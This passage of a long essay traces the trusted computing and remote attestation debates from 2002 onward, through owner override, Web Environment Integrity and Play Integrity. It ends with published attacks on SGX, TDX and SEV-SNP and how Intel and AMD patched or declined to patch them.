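Schoen's other main example was Samba, a free program that can replace a Windows file server. Its developers studied how Windows machines exchange files and wrote their own version without Microsoft's cooperation. Windows PCs could not distinguish the two, so a company could use Samba instead of buying a Windows server. With attestation, Windows could check what software the server was running and connect only to Microsoft's. Samba's developers could still copy every message perfectly, but they could not produce the signed measurement of a Microsoft server.

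Unlike encryption, which lets a user keep a secret, attestation also lets an outsider check up on the user. Schoen argued that whether this helps or harms the user depends on whether the outsider shares the user's interests. He proposed to change only attestation, so Safford's examples of protected keys and files did not count against his proposal.

The industry had also promoted the use that worried him. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, quoted a January 2000 TCPA white paper that described a company checking a subscriber's PC before sending content and making the final decision on whether the PC is trustworthy.

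Attestation could reduce competition even if nobody intended it to. A verifier has to examine a system before deciding whether to accept its measurements. In *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (2004), Schoen estimated that proving a new system as secure as an old one might cost millions of dollars. Developers would examine the most common systems first. Users of rare systems would find that fewer services accepted them, which would make those systems rarer still. Samba's developers had done the work of making it compatible with Windows themselves, because they wanted compatibility. With attestation, operators of Windows servers would have to do some of that work, though they had little reason to do it.

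Schoen found a small example of this in Netrek, an old multiplayer game with published source code. Its developers welcomed versions written by other people, but to stop cheating, the game's servers admitted only approved copies of the program. Anyone could change the code, but nobody could play online with a changed version until somebody had examined and approved it. Netrek made these checks in software, without a special chip. The example shows that Anderson's warning about free software was reasonable in the part Safford had not answered, and that the problem can arise without a hostile monopoly.

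*EFF Report on Trusted Computing* replied that Schoen was wrong to blame attestation for lock-in, because a word processor can seal its files against rival programs even on a computer that never sends an attestation. This is correct for files that a program creates itself, and Schoen had acknowledged that sealed storage could make lock-in worse. But sealed storage does not explain the Samba case, in which one computer refuses to talk to another. For protected music and films, attestation ensures that the file first goes to an approved program, and sealed storage then prevents other programs from opening it.

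### Whether anyone could refuse

Defenders of trusted computing often said that attestation was voluntary because an owner could turn the chip off or decline a particular request. *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* argued that a service that demanded an attestation did not limit anyone's choice, because users could go without the service. The report also considered it unfair to assume that the same services would exist without attestation, since attestation might let companies offer services they could not otherwise afford to provide.

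The argument is convincing for a new service. If a studio would never have released its films online without attestation, people who decline to attest are no worse off than before.

It is much weaker for services that people already use. Schoen pointed out that someone with an unusual operating system could lose access to such a service because of other people's choices. If a bank has 10,000 customers and only 500 can provide an attestation, demanding one would drive away the other 9,500. Once 9,800 can provide one, the bank risks losing only 200. Each customer who agrees to provide one reduces the number the bank would lose by refusing the rest. In its white paper, the alliance had looked forward to a time when every PC would have the necessary hardware.

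Anderson observed that turning the chip off does not help here, because the machine then does not release the keys to the owner's protected files and bank account. He thought the consequences of switching it off might be intolerable by 2008.

Schoen compared the freedom to attest with the freedom to prove how one voted. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that the secret ballot protects voters by taking away their power to prove their choice. The secrecy has to be compulsory, because if voters could get a receipt, an employer could demand to see it and assume the worst of anyone who refused. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, an article for Linux Journal in December 2003, Schoen wrote that a site demanding an attestation would get either the truth or "a highly suspicious 'No Comment'".

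The comparison is imperfect, since a bank has a legitimate interest in whether a virus controls its customer's PC, while an employer has none in how an employee votes. But it shows why a right to refuse may be worth little when refusing carries a penalty.

Defenders also expected competition to protect customers. *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* argued that if customers hated one company's terms, another would win them over with better ones. Schoen doubted this for books, music and films, because copyright often leaves only one seller for a given work. A reader who dislikes a newspaper's terms, for example, can't get the same newspaper elsewhere.

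### Owner override

Schoen wanted to keep attestation as a defence against intruders but prevent its use against owners. His proposal, owner override, would let a computer's owner order the TPM to sign a report with register values she chose instead of the real ones. She would have to be physically present and prove that she owned the machine. The signature would be genuine, so a verifier could not tell an overridden report from an ordinary one.

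In the earlier example with two-digit hashes, a machine with approved software ended with 11 in its register. Suppose a virus alters the operating system, so that the register holds 16. The virus cannot use the override, which requires a person sitting at the machine, so the bank receives 16 and refuses to send private data. Now suppose the owner replaces the application herself and the register holds 09. She can tell the chip to report 11, and the bank accepts the report.

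With the override available, a report of 11 means that either the machine runs the approved software or its owner has chosen to report 11 anyway. The bank can rely on the report only as far as it trusts the owner. In Schoen's terms, attestation would reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge but let her conceal changes she made deliberately.

| Purpose | Attestation as designed | With owner override |
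|---|---|---|
| A bank detects a virus on a customer's PC | Works | Works |
| A company checks the laptops it owns | Works | Works, because employees are not the owner |
| A website insists on one browser | Works | Fails |
| A film company keeps viewers from copying | Works | Fails |
| An online game excludes altered programs | Works | Fails |
| A research project checks calculations on volunteers' PCs | Works | Fails |

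Schoen acknowledged these losses. Game players would still be able to cheat, and research projects such as SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search for signs of extraterrestrial life, would still be unable to rule out false results. Sellers could not reliably enforce copying rules. Users would still be hard to protect from some of their own mistakes, because an owner could override a rule meant to help her. More generally, nobody could send data to a distrusted person's computer and control what happened to it there. Later proposals for monitoring AI chips would require this kind of control. Schoen thought the losses acceptable because PCs had never offered these protections.

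*EFF Report on Trusted Computing* compared the override to "fixing" digital certificates by letting anyone forge them. Its author thought it would be simpler to leave attestation out. But the override would let only the owner alter her own reports, which matters when she and the verifier both want to find a virus. The objection is right about games and film sales, where the verifier wants to check the owner.

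Stefan Bechtold, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, thought the proposal did both too little and too much. In *Owner Override*, he explained that a company could still lock out competitors by putting a shared secret in its program and protecting that secret with sealed storage. Its server would then accept connections only from programs that had the secret. The average user would find this hard to get around, even with an override. The override would also disable every service that needed to guard against dishonest users, including some he saw no reason to prevent. He suspected that laws against circumventing copy protection might make some overrides illegal.

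The Trusted Computing Group's member companies resisted the idea of an override. They told Schoen that it would undermine contracts between businesses. For example, one company might promise to keep another's trade secrets on machines that enforced certain rules, and an override would make that promise easier to break.

As an alternative, Schoen suggested in 2004 that the chip could give its owner the private key that signs reports, so that she could write her own. This would have the same effect as an override with fewer changes to the design. He also suggested that the Trusted Computing Group could remove attestation and use only sealed storage. The owner would start the machine from trusted media and seal a secret to that state. If the machine could later recover the secret, she would know that its software had not changed, but a stranger would learn nothing from this test.

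To preserve contracts between businesses, Schoen suggested letting an independent party certify a chip only for named verifiers. He also proposed "slow attestations", whose signatures would take a lot of computing to check. If each check took an hour, a company could verify twenty laptops in twenty machine-hours, while a bank with a million customers would need a million. Some companies could still afford the machines, so the scheme would discourage mass use without preventing it. Schoen had not worked out the certification idea in detail, and he admitted that the override needed research into how people would operate it.

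### A rule against misuse

Bechtold proposed instead to leave the technology alone and regulate how verifiers used it. He called this "integrity metrics misuse regulation", since measurements were then also known as integrity metrics. Under his proposal, a service could always demand a truthful report and could reject a system for security reasons, but not if the system was just as secure as those it accepted. AOL, for instance, could shut an unsafe program out of its instant-messaging network, but not Yahoo's program merely because Yahoo was a competitor.

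The 2002 settlement of the US antitrust case against Microsoft was a partial model. It allowed Microsoft to withhold some technical information about its security and copy-protection systems, but not in order to prevent competition.

This rule would preserve everything that owner override gives up. A game could still exclude cheats, and a research project could still check its volunteers' machines. But people would depend on a regulator or court to detect and stop abuse, whereas an owner could use the override immediately and without anyone's help. Bechtold doubted that the United States would adopt such a rule soon. He also saw that companies could easily disguise a commercial motive as a security concern, a danger that the court approving the Microsoft settlement had also noted.

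Schoen later described how a service may reject a rare operating system simply because nobody has paid to examine it. This is a further difficulty for Bechtold's rule, which would first require somebody to show that the system was as secure as the ones the service accepts. The rule as he outlined it did not say who would pay for this. The override avoids the expense because the owner can report the measurements of a system that the service already accepts.

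Bechtold did not decide between them. He suspected that lawyers would tend to favour the misuse rule and technologists the override.

### The Trusted Computing Group's answer

The Trusted Computing Group responded with a voluntary code, the *Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles*, which it circulated in draft in 2004. The group's summary of the document lists owner control among its aims, along with products that work together and data that users can move elsewhere. In a briefing to a US government advisory board that year, the group described its goal as robust security "with user control and privacy" (Trusted Computing Group, 2004).

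The draft opposed "coercion" to make people use the TPM, but allowed exceptions where it was "completely appropriate". It suggested that a bank might not stay solvent for long without insisting on attestation. Schoen replied that banks were managing without attestation, and that most companies describe any controversial decision as necessary for their business.

The draft also said that programs should refuse to work with other systems only for "clearly-articulated security goals", but it did not specify to whom a company had to articulate them. Schoen's deeper objection was that almost anything can be a security goal. To a music company, a customer who copies a song is an attacker, and stopping her is security. A ban on misuse that relies on the word "security", such as Bechtold's, also has to specify whose security counts.

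He also criticised the document for treating owners as in control if they could turn attestation on or off, or allow it case by case. By that standard, he wrote, a person controls a computer if she can operate its power switch.

The final version, published in 2005, answered one of these criticisms by requiring security goals to be "clearly-disclosed and publicly-available". It also described coercion as an inappropriate use of the technology. But Bechtold, reviewing the text for Stanford CIS (2005), found that it still did not define security or explain when pressure on a customer amounted to coercion. Under the final version, a service should require the technology only if it needed that level of security, which left the service to judge its own needs.

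The Trusted Computing Group could not punish anyone who ignored the principles. It said that preventing coercion and anticompetitive behaviour was outside its scope, and it hoped that public review or independent auditors would check whether companies complied. Schoen had already contrasted this approach with Intel's licence for a copy-protection technology called DTCP, a binding 49-page contract with detailed rules for manufacturers. He could not see why Intel could bind companies to restrict consumers but not to protect them.

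Anderson argued at a conference in Berlin in January 2005 that the Trusted Computing Group should have held the patents itself and used licences to control what companies did with the technology. Bechtold had heard that the group's members were unlikely to pool their patents, and he thought the principles might be the best such an organisation could produce.

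## What was built after 2004 and which predictions came true

Microsoft never finished NGSCB, the system that most of the argument had been about. Microsoft (2003) had told customers that it would be part of "Longhorn", the next version of Windows. But to use the protected memory, developers had to split a program in two and rewrite one half to run on the Nexus. Customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs, and in 2004 Microsoft announced a redesign. According to reports in 2005, Microsoft had cut the plan again so that Longhorn, by then badly late, could ship as Windows Vista.

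Vista came out in 2006 with BitLocker disk encryption, which uses the TPM's sealed storage but sends no report to anyone. Microsoft therefore shipped roughly the part Schoen wanted to keep and left out the part he objected to. The accounts of both cuts mention developers' reluctance and the schedule, and give little sign that the critics caused them.

### A chip that few programs use

BitLocker brought TPMs into use on millions of business computers, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Windows 11 later required a TPM 2.0 for installation. For new Windows machines, that requirement nearly fulfils the alliance's hope in 2000 that every PC would have the hardware.

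The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, linked Microsoft's TPM requirement to copy protection and claimed that most major streaming services used the TPM to decrypt video. Garrett (2025), in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM*, rejected that claim, though he said he did not know Microsoft's real motive for the requirement. A TPM is far too slow to decrypt video. When a streaming service requires hardware protection, the graphics processor decrypts the video without the TPM.

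Few other programs use the chip either. Ignat Korchagin, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, told a Linux conference that adoption was "quite low" outside the operating system's own features. In *TPMs and the Linux Kernel* (2025), he blamed the difficulty of programming for the chip, because Intel and IBM promote competing software and there is no standard format for keys.

Intel made a separate attempt with SGX, which reached consumer processors in 2015. An SGX report covers one program instead of the whole boot sequence, so a verifier only has to recognise one hash. Film companies used SGX to protect Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. But the first version had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, and developers again had to divide their programs into trusted and untrusted parts. Intel withdrew SGX from consumer processors in 2021 and kept it on servers. Unmitigated Risk concludes that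 copy protection on desktops alone could not sustain the technology. By 2021, researchers had also spent four years finding ways to break SGX.

### Phones and games

Attestation to strangers became common on Android phones. Google first offered app developers a check called SafetyNet, then replaced it with Play Integrity. An app requests a verdict on the phone, and the developer decides what to do with the result. Techno Artists News' *Googles "Web Integrity" Android API Could Kill "alternative" Media Clients* (2023) describes the check as looking for root access, which gives the owner full control of the operating system. If the check finds it, games, media players and banking apps may not run.

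This affects people who replace the manufacturer's software, whatever their reasons. Much of Android's source code is public, and anyone may build a modified version. But Google's checks depend on Google Mobile Services, a package that Google licenses to phone makers. An alternative system can get security fixes faster than the manufacturer's software and still fail the check, because the check tests whether Google recognises the system. Schoen had described the same arrangement in the game Netrek.

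PC games have moved the same way. In *Yes for DRM*, a discussion among readers of the Linux news site LWN, excors (2025) wrote that the shooter Valorant had required secure boot from some or all of its Windows players for at least four years. Some cheats run Windows inside a hypervisor that imitates a TPM and reports nothing suspicious, and attestation exposes the imitation. In a second comment, excors thought Valorant mainly used the TPM as a hardware identity, so that banned players could not just open a new account. Some players evade bans by fitting a separate TPM chip and replacing it after each one. Direct Anonymous Attestation was invented to prevent this kind of identification. This account of Valorant comes from a pseudonymous reader, not the game's publisher.

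### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023, Google proposed to give websites a similar check. *Intent to Prototype* (Wiser, 2023) announced the plan on 8 May to developers of Chromium, the open-source code behind the Chrome browser. A website would ask the browser for a token, and the browser would pass the request to an attester, such as Google Play. The attester would sign a verdict on whether it considered the device trustworthy. The website's server would check the signature and decide how to treat the visitor. The first version would cover only Android.

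9to5Google reported that Google's listed uses included detecting automated traffic on advertisements, bulk account creation, password guessing and cheating in web games.

Twenty years earlier, Schoen's report for EFF (2003) had begun its examples of abuse with a website that turns away anyone who declines to attest or who runs unapproved software. Web Environment Integrity would have made this possible. Schoen had also expected sites to force advertising on visitors, whereas Google wanted Web Environment Integrity to help sites prove that the visitors who saw advertisements were human.

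The match was not exact, because Schoen imagined the website judging the software itself, whereas Google's proposal put an attester in between. Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that users would have lost control to both the attester, which would choose the acceptable devices and operating systems, and the website, which would choose the acceptable software.

Google also suggested a "holdback" to reduce the danger of exclusion. Chrome would withhold the token in perhaps 5 or 10% of cases, even on a device that could supply one. Schoen had complained that refusing to attest would look highly suspicious, and the holdback was meant to make missing tokens too common to arouse suspicion.

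In the earlier example, 9,800 of a bank's 10,000 customers could attest, so refusing the others put only 200 at risk. A 5% holdback would affect another 490. Even if every customer had the hardware, a bank that required a token would still turn away 500.

The same feature helped dishonest visitors. A fraudster could send no token and look just like someone in the holdback, so a website that admitted everyone without a token would catch fewer fraudsters. In *WEI?*, EFF also doubted that the holdback would protect honest users. Many sites might accept losing the held-back visitors, or tell people to reset their browser data until Chrome supplied a token. If each reset gave a fresh 5% chance of being held back, only one visitor in 400 would be held back twice in a row. EFF also pointed out that Google would choose the percentage, and that its advertising business would gain from a small one.

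EFF's main objection, which Schoen had made on its behalf in 2003, was that people would no longer be able to misdescribe their software to a website. EFF did not want to ban attestation everywhere. It thought attestation might be useful where the person who controls the device wants the report to be accurate. For example, makers of voting machines might use it to check machines in the field, and human rights workers might use it to have trusted experts check their devices for spyware.

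Opposition grew in July. Someone who had recently left the Chrome team wrote to the developers' list asking former colleagues to retract the proposal and keep the web open. Times News' *Google bins integrity API* (2023) reports that the Google engineers then restricted who could comment on the project's page and stopped developing the project in public.

That September, Google's Philipp Pfeiffenberger explained at a meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, why the company had stopped exploring the proposal for the web. According to the minutes, W3C's *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting* (2023), he said feedback had convinced Google that the holdback did not go far enough, since neither browsers nor users had any incentive to maintain it. He said people were also worried about unlocked devices and about whether new platforms could join, and he listed "No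 DRM for the web" among the lessons. Nick Doty of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that people had raised these concerns before the public reaction, so they should not have been a surprise.

Google (2023) announced the decision on 2 November. It kept a narrower version for web content displayed inside Android apps and planned to try it with a few media companies.

Automated visitors remained a problem. At the W3C meeting, Apple's John Wilander suggested that a website could tell the browser to allow, for example, ten requests a day. Pfeiffenberger answered that a user can modify the browser. A limit has to depend on something an attacker cannot cheaply obtain in bulk, such as an attested phone.

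Apple had already taken this approach in 2022 with Private Access Tokens, which give each device a limited supply of anonymous tokens to present to websites. Mozilla objects that a token still shows that the device follows Apple's rules about acceptable software. The journalist Thomas Claburn (2023), quoted in *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API*, thought Apple's scheme less worrying than Google's because far fewer people use Apple's Safari browser.

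Mozilla wants to replace the hardware with other scarce things, such as a paid subscription or a long-held account. A VPN company could vouch for its subscribers, and a website would learn only that a visitor was within its limit, not who had vouched for her. Mozilla began sketching the design with Cloudflare, the Chrome team and others in May 2026, and much of it is unfinished. The design could slow down bots without reporting on the visitor's software, but it would not help a game detect an altered program.

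### The predictions of 2002 and 2003

| Prediction | Made by | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites will shut out software they dislike | Schoen | Partly borne out |
| Refusing to attest will become too costly | Anderson, Schoen | Partly borne out |
| Protected documents will lock customers in | Anderson | Not borne out |
| Authorities will delete files remotely | Anderson | Not borne out in the form he described |
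| Paying by card online will require an approved PC | Anderson | Not borne out |
| Hardware will enforce copy protection | Anderson, Schoen | Partly borne out |
| Modified free software will be shut out | Anderson | Partly borne out |
| Attestation will stop cheating in games | Schoen | Partly borne out |
| The chip's functions will move into the main processor | Anderson | Borne out |
| The chip will mainly protect its owner's keys and files | Safford | Borne out, on a small scale |

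Schoen's browser prediction came true in apps but not on the open web, where a bank still cannot reliably tell which browser its customer uses. A bank can now refuse a modified phone through its app while serving the same phone through its website.

The consequences of refusing also differed between PCs and phones. Anderson thought that turning the technology off might be intolerable by 2008. In 2008, a PC owner who turned off her TPM lost little more than a convenient way to unlock an encrypted disk. Schoen gave no date, and his account of pressure fits Android well. An owner may unlock her phone's bootloader, but her banking app may then stop working.

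Anderson's prediction that a law firm with a thousand clients would need their permission to leave Microsoft Office did not come true. Some products of the kind he feared did exist. Dark Reading's *Yes, Trusted Computing Is Used For DRM* describes a Lenovo system that used the trusted computing chip to restrict a document and record the fingerprint of everyone who opened it. But such systems did not become the normal way to exchange documents, and Samba still works with Windows. Trusted computing therefore did not raise the cost of switching, so Anderson's estimate that Microsoft's value would double was never fairly tested.

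His censorship scenario depended on protected applications and policy servers that disappeared with NGSCB. Remote deletion did happen elsewhere. In 2009 Amazon removed copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles after a dispute over the rights. Amazon didn't need attestation to do this because it controlled the Kindle's software.

Anderson had wondered whether within ten years it would be inconvenient to shop online by credit card without a trusted PC. Twenty years later, a Visa representative at the W3C meeting was still interested in using fingerprinting, which recognises a browser by details such as its fonts and screen size, to judge whether a buyer was the right person. The payments industry would have had less use for fingerprinting if it could demand attestations from PCs.

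The critics were right that media companies wanted hardware to enforce copying rules, but wrong about which hardware. The companies used SGX for Blu-ray, and for streaming they used the protected video path in graphics processors. On Android they rely on Widevine, a Google system that Netflix requires for high-definition video. Stallman himself wrote in 2015 that the TPM had been "a total failure" for copy protection. This supports Safford's argument that the chip was badly suited to copy protection, but not his suggestion that the wider worry was misplaced.

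Free software fared better on PCs than Anderson expected. Linux can use the TPM to protect its own users, and nobody needs a certificate from the Trusted Computing Group to run it. His warning was nearly right for Android, where people may change the code but then lose access to some apps. Games also came closer to what he and Schoen expected. excors considered Valorant's system fairly successful, but some players get around it by swapping their chips.

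Anderson expected the chip to be built into the main processor and become harder to attack. Safford dismissed the claim of greater tamper resistance as "pure speculation". Many PCs now have a TPM built into the processor's firmware, and players banned from Valorant seem to find it harder to evade the ban with one of these than with a separate chip. This difference is weak evidence about security in general, but it is consistent with Anderson's reasoning.

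Safford's forecast has held up reasonably well. The TPM is most often used to protect the owner's disk, and it more typically defends against a thief who steals the computer than against the owner. He had also hoped that people would keep their personal authentication keys in the chip, but a shortage of programs that supported it limited its use. Phones did more to achieve this aim. Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate processor introduced with the iPhone 5s in 2013, protects fingerprints and keys even from an attacker who has taken over the main operating system. Unmitigated Risk argues that it succeeded because users never had to set it up and it protected things they cared about.

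### Why phones attest to strangers and PCs mostly do not

A stranger can use a TPM's report only if they know what the registers should contain. Unmitigated Risk argues that the chips had so little effect mainly because "nobody built the infrastructure" to distribute these reference values and keep them current.

A verifier needs far fewer reference values if it checks each component in the boot log instead of only the final register value. Suppose a bank's customers have, between them, 2,000 versions of firmware, 20 bootloaders and 50 builds of an operating system. If these can occur in any combination, a single register has 2,000 × 20 × 50, or 2 million, possible final values. With the boot log, the bank can check each component separately and needs only 2,070 entries. But it must still get every entry from someone who knows that the component is genuine, and it must add new entries quickly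 when a manufacturer issues a patch, or it will turn away customers who update promptly.

Cyberax (2025) observed in *Yes for DRM* that a company can install software on its own laptops in a clean environment and record the resulting hashes, whereas nobody can calculate the hashes in advance for an arbitrary PC. A determined cheat can also tamper with the machine during installation, leaving no clean state to record.

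SLi (2025) was more optimistic in *Yes for DRM*, which describes a game server that reads the log along with a freshly signed TPM report. The server could accept any component signed by a trusted company, which would shorten the list considerably, but it would have to trust every signed driver, including those with flaws that let an attacker in.

Even organisations with specialist staff still struggle with reference values. In a December 2025 survey by the research company IDC, cited by Unmitigated Risk, 84% of respondents named checking attestations as the top challenge in adopting confidential computing. The Internet Engineering Task Force has nearly settled a standard format for publishing reference values, but few manufacturers publish any.

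This cannot be the whole explanation, because SGX verifiers needed only one hash for each version of a program, and attestation still did not spread among home users. Developers had to rewrite their programs for SGX, which worked only on Intel processors. A shop or bank that required it would have excluded customers with older PCs or AMD processors.

Public opposition explains only some of these outcomes. It helped to defeat the Pentium III serial number and then Web Environment Integrity, but NGSCB appears to have shrunk for other reasons, and protest did not stop Play Integrity or Valorant. Google gave up Web Environment Integrity but kept Play Integrity, its scheme for apps. The web proposal would have started on Android, with Google Play as an attester, and Google already knew which devices to accept and could have supplied the verdicts. But it needed other browser makers and standards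 bodies to go along, and they had a public place to object, whereas an app developer needs only Google's agreement to adopt Play Integrity.

Control by one firm fits the most cases. Google decides which Android devices count as genuine, runs the checking service and gives app developers a simple answer, so they don't have to keep a list of hashes. Apple has the same control over its own devices, and employers have it over company laptops. This control helps largely because whoever approves the software already knows what the measurements should be, which solves the reference value problem. A dominant firm can also get the hardware to nearly every customer before any service requires it.

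Microsoft had only part of this control, because hundreds of other companies made the PCs, firmware and drivers, and many owners ran old software for years. The Windows 11 requirement reduces that variety. Valorant's publisher took advantage of this before anyone had catalogued the world's PCs, because a game company can accept turning away some innocent users, which a bank usually cannot.

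## How attestation was broken and how chip makers responded, 2018 to 2026

Even a bank with a complete list of reference values relies on the signature on each report, which is made with a private key that only the chip is supposed to hold. In the earlier example with two-digit hashes, a verifier accepts a machine whose final register value is 11. Someone who has copied a chip's signing key can use an ordinary laptop to sign a report containing 11 and the verifier's nonce. The signature, nonce and measurement all pass, so the verifier accepts a report about software that never ran.

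If an attacker can extract attestation keys from a processor, they can use them to forge attestations. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on Intel's SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, describes an emulator that runs commercial SGX programs outside SGX and passes Intel's attestation checks with keys extracted from real processors. SGX also offered a privacy mode that, like Direct Anonymous Attestation with a random base, kept a verifier from noticing if a hundred machines used the same stolen key.

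An attacker can also get the chip to sign a false measurement without extracting the key. This attack requires a genuine machine for every false report, whereas a copied key works anywhere until somebody revokes it.

### The attacks

In 2018, Foreshadow let someone who controlled a PC's software read memory that SGX was supposed to protect, including the attestation keys. Intel issued an update, but researchers found other ways to get the same result. According to defuse.ca, in 2020 SGAxe leaked the keys needed to forge SGX reports. ÆPIC Leak exposed enclave signing keys again in 2022, and Downfall exposed protected data in 2023.

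By then the industry was moving from enclaves on PCs to confidential virtual machines on servers, a change that *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls pivotal. The paper's attack, disclosed in October 2025, let someone with physical access to a current server extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protections with less than $1,000 of equipment. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the attack also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the confidential virtual machine on the main processor.

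*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker who controls a server's software needs one brief physical visit and $159 of parts to make an up-to-date Intel TDX machine issue false reports.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. Someone who controls the server's hypervisor and BIOS can read and change a confidential virtual machine, or make a malicious one produce the attestation report of a harmless one. Skyfall, made public the same week in November 2026, lets a malicious hypervisor read protected data on AMD servers.

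In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that a user can check a report from a genuine server and still send her data to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection between user and server, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp, among others. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is now building formal verification, a mathematical check of the protocol's logic, into its standard for such connections.

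### Restoring trust in a machine

To repair a flaw, Intel first writes new microcode, which controls how the processor carries out instructions. Motherboard makers build the microcode into a BIOS update, and the owner installs it and restarts the machine. The update raises the processor's security version number. A processor can derive keys only for its current version and earlier ones, so an unpatched machine cannot pass as a patched one. Finally, Intel's attestation service stops marking the old version as trusted.

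If Intel takes this last step early, verifiers will reject the machines of honest owners whose motherboard maker has not yet issued an update. If Intel waits, verifiers will keep accepting machines from which an attacker can extract the keys.

Van Schaik and colleagues measured the delay by downloading every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searching them for fixes to six SGX flaws. The median manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to provide fixes for half its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers assumed that every product that could receive a fix had received it by the end of the survey, and they did not count the time owners took to install it. An earlier study of ordinary software found that 78.8% of security fixes were ready by the day of disclosure.

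Microsoft could deliver the microcode faster through Windows, within a week in half the cases. But Windows loads it too late in startup to change the version number, so a PC could have the fix and still fail attestation.

ÆPIC Leak shows how long the last step can take. Its discoverers reported it to Intel in December 2021 and published it, with working code, on 9 August 2022. Intel planned to stop trusting unpatched machines by 7 March 2023, 210 days after publication. Two months after publication, van Schaik and colleagues found that Intel's service still marked vulnerable machines as fully trusted. After they reported this, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some processors, 112 days after publication, and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

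Anyone could have used that gap against the Secret Network, a blockchain that promised private transactions and kept the same master key inside SGX on every participating machine. The researchers bought a vulnerable PC, joined the network by following its ordinary instructions, and extracted the key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, on their SGX.Fail website, reports that the developers stopped new machines from joining three days after the warning. The developers estimated that 4% of the machines already registered were potentially vulnerable. The owner of a vulnerable machine already on the network could still extract the key after the freeze, and nobody can establish whether any owner did.

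Revocation could stop new machines from receiving the key, but it could not recover a key the network had already handed out. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend dividing data among several keys so that one leak exposes less. SGX.Fail suggests that the network could freeze registration automatically as soon as anyone announces a flaw.

In their other case, the verifier, CyberLink, ignored correct warnings from Intel's service. CyberLink made PowerDVD, the only software licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on PCs. It accepted machines that the service had flagged as out of date, because few people will update their BIOS to watch a film. The researchers extracted the attestation keys from a PC that was still vulnerable to Foreshadow four years after that attack became public. CyberLink's server then supplied disc keys to their emulator.

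Intel improved the process after 2022. When Downfall became public in August 2023, Intel released the data needed to reject unpatched machines the same day, so a strict verifier no longer had to wait for Intel's deadline. Intel also let operating systems raise the version number themselves on newer SGX platforms. Neither change helped owners of the oldest SGX processors, which were no longer supported and got no fix for Downfall.

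AMD puts its firmware version numbers in each attestation report, and its advisories list the minimum versions a verifier should accept. After Google's researchers found that attackers could load malicious microcode, AMD issued a fix, and a customer's virtual machine can confirm from the report that it is installed. The check only works for customers who read the advisories and raise the minimum version they accept.

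Customers also need to know that a flaw exists. AMD's advisory *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) concerns Fabricked, an earlier attack by some of the researchers behind Mior. AMD released the first server fix on 26 November 2025 and published the advisory on 14 April 2026. During those four and a half months, a careful operator could patch its servers before most attackers knew of the flaw, but customers had no reason to insist on the patch.

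The fixes for Mior and Skyfall are also arriving in stages. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD lists security firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August. AMD planned to give server makers the wider platform updates in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Owners then have to wait for a BIOS update from their server maker, which is where van Schaik and colleagues found the long delays.

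Chip makers have also tried to find flaws before outsiders do. Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration* describes a joint review that found five vulnerabilities and 35 further weaknesses in TDX. Intel patched all five vulnerabilities. In August 2026, Intel (2026) announced fixes for more high-severity flaws in the same firmware, so the review had not found them all.

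Intel expects customers' programmers to fix some leaks themselves. The TDXRay attack, published in 2026, let a malicious cloud operator infer what a confidential virtual machine was processing. Intel said that April, in a reply also titled *TDXRay*, that programs could prevent this kind of leak by following its guidance on side channels, which are leaks through a system's physical or timing behaviour. A customer cannot tell from a valid measurement whether the programmers followed that guidance.

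### Attacks that the makers exclude

Updates cannot fix some flaws. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, explains that TEE.fail exploits the memory encryption built into the processor, which microcode cannot change. The weakness will last as long as the hardware does, and it affects every TDX processor since Intel's fourth-generation Xeon Scalable. In March 2026, the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices. That key protects other keys that Intel built permanently into the chip and that no update can replace.

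Intel and AMD did not offer a fix for TEE.fail. Each publishes a threat model, which lists the attackers its product is meant to resist, and neither includes someone who attaches equipment to the memory. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research "does not change" its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD had already given this reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for not fixing an earlier physical attack.

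AMD has sometimes fixed flaws outside its threat model. In December 2024, it responded to BadRAM, another attack on server memory, with new firmware and advice on physical security, according to TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed, letting hackers infilitrate your devices*. Some machines were open to BadRAM even without physical access, which gave AMD a stronger reason to act. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns a flaw that does require physical access. AMD called it outside the threat model and fixed it anyway, as "defense-in-depth". The threat model therefore covers what AMD promises to resist, but AMD may also fix other flaws when firmware can do it.

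| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (Intel, 2018) | Control of the machine's software | Microcode update |
| ÆPIC Leak (Intel, 2022) | Control of the machine's software | Microcode update; Intel stopped trusting the first unpatched machines after 112 days |
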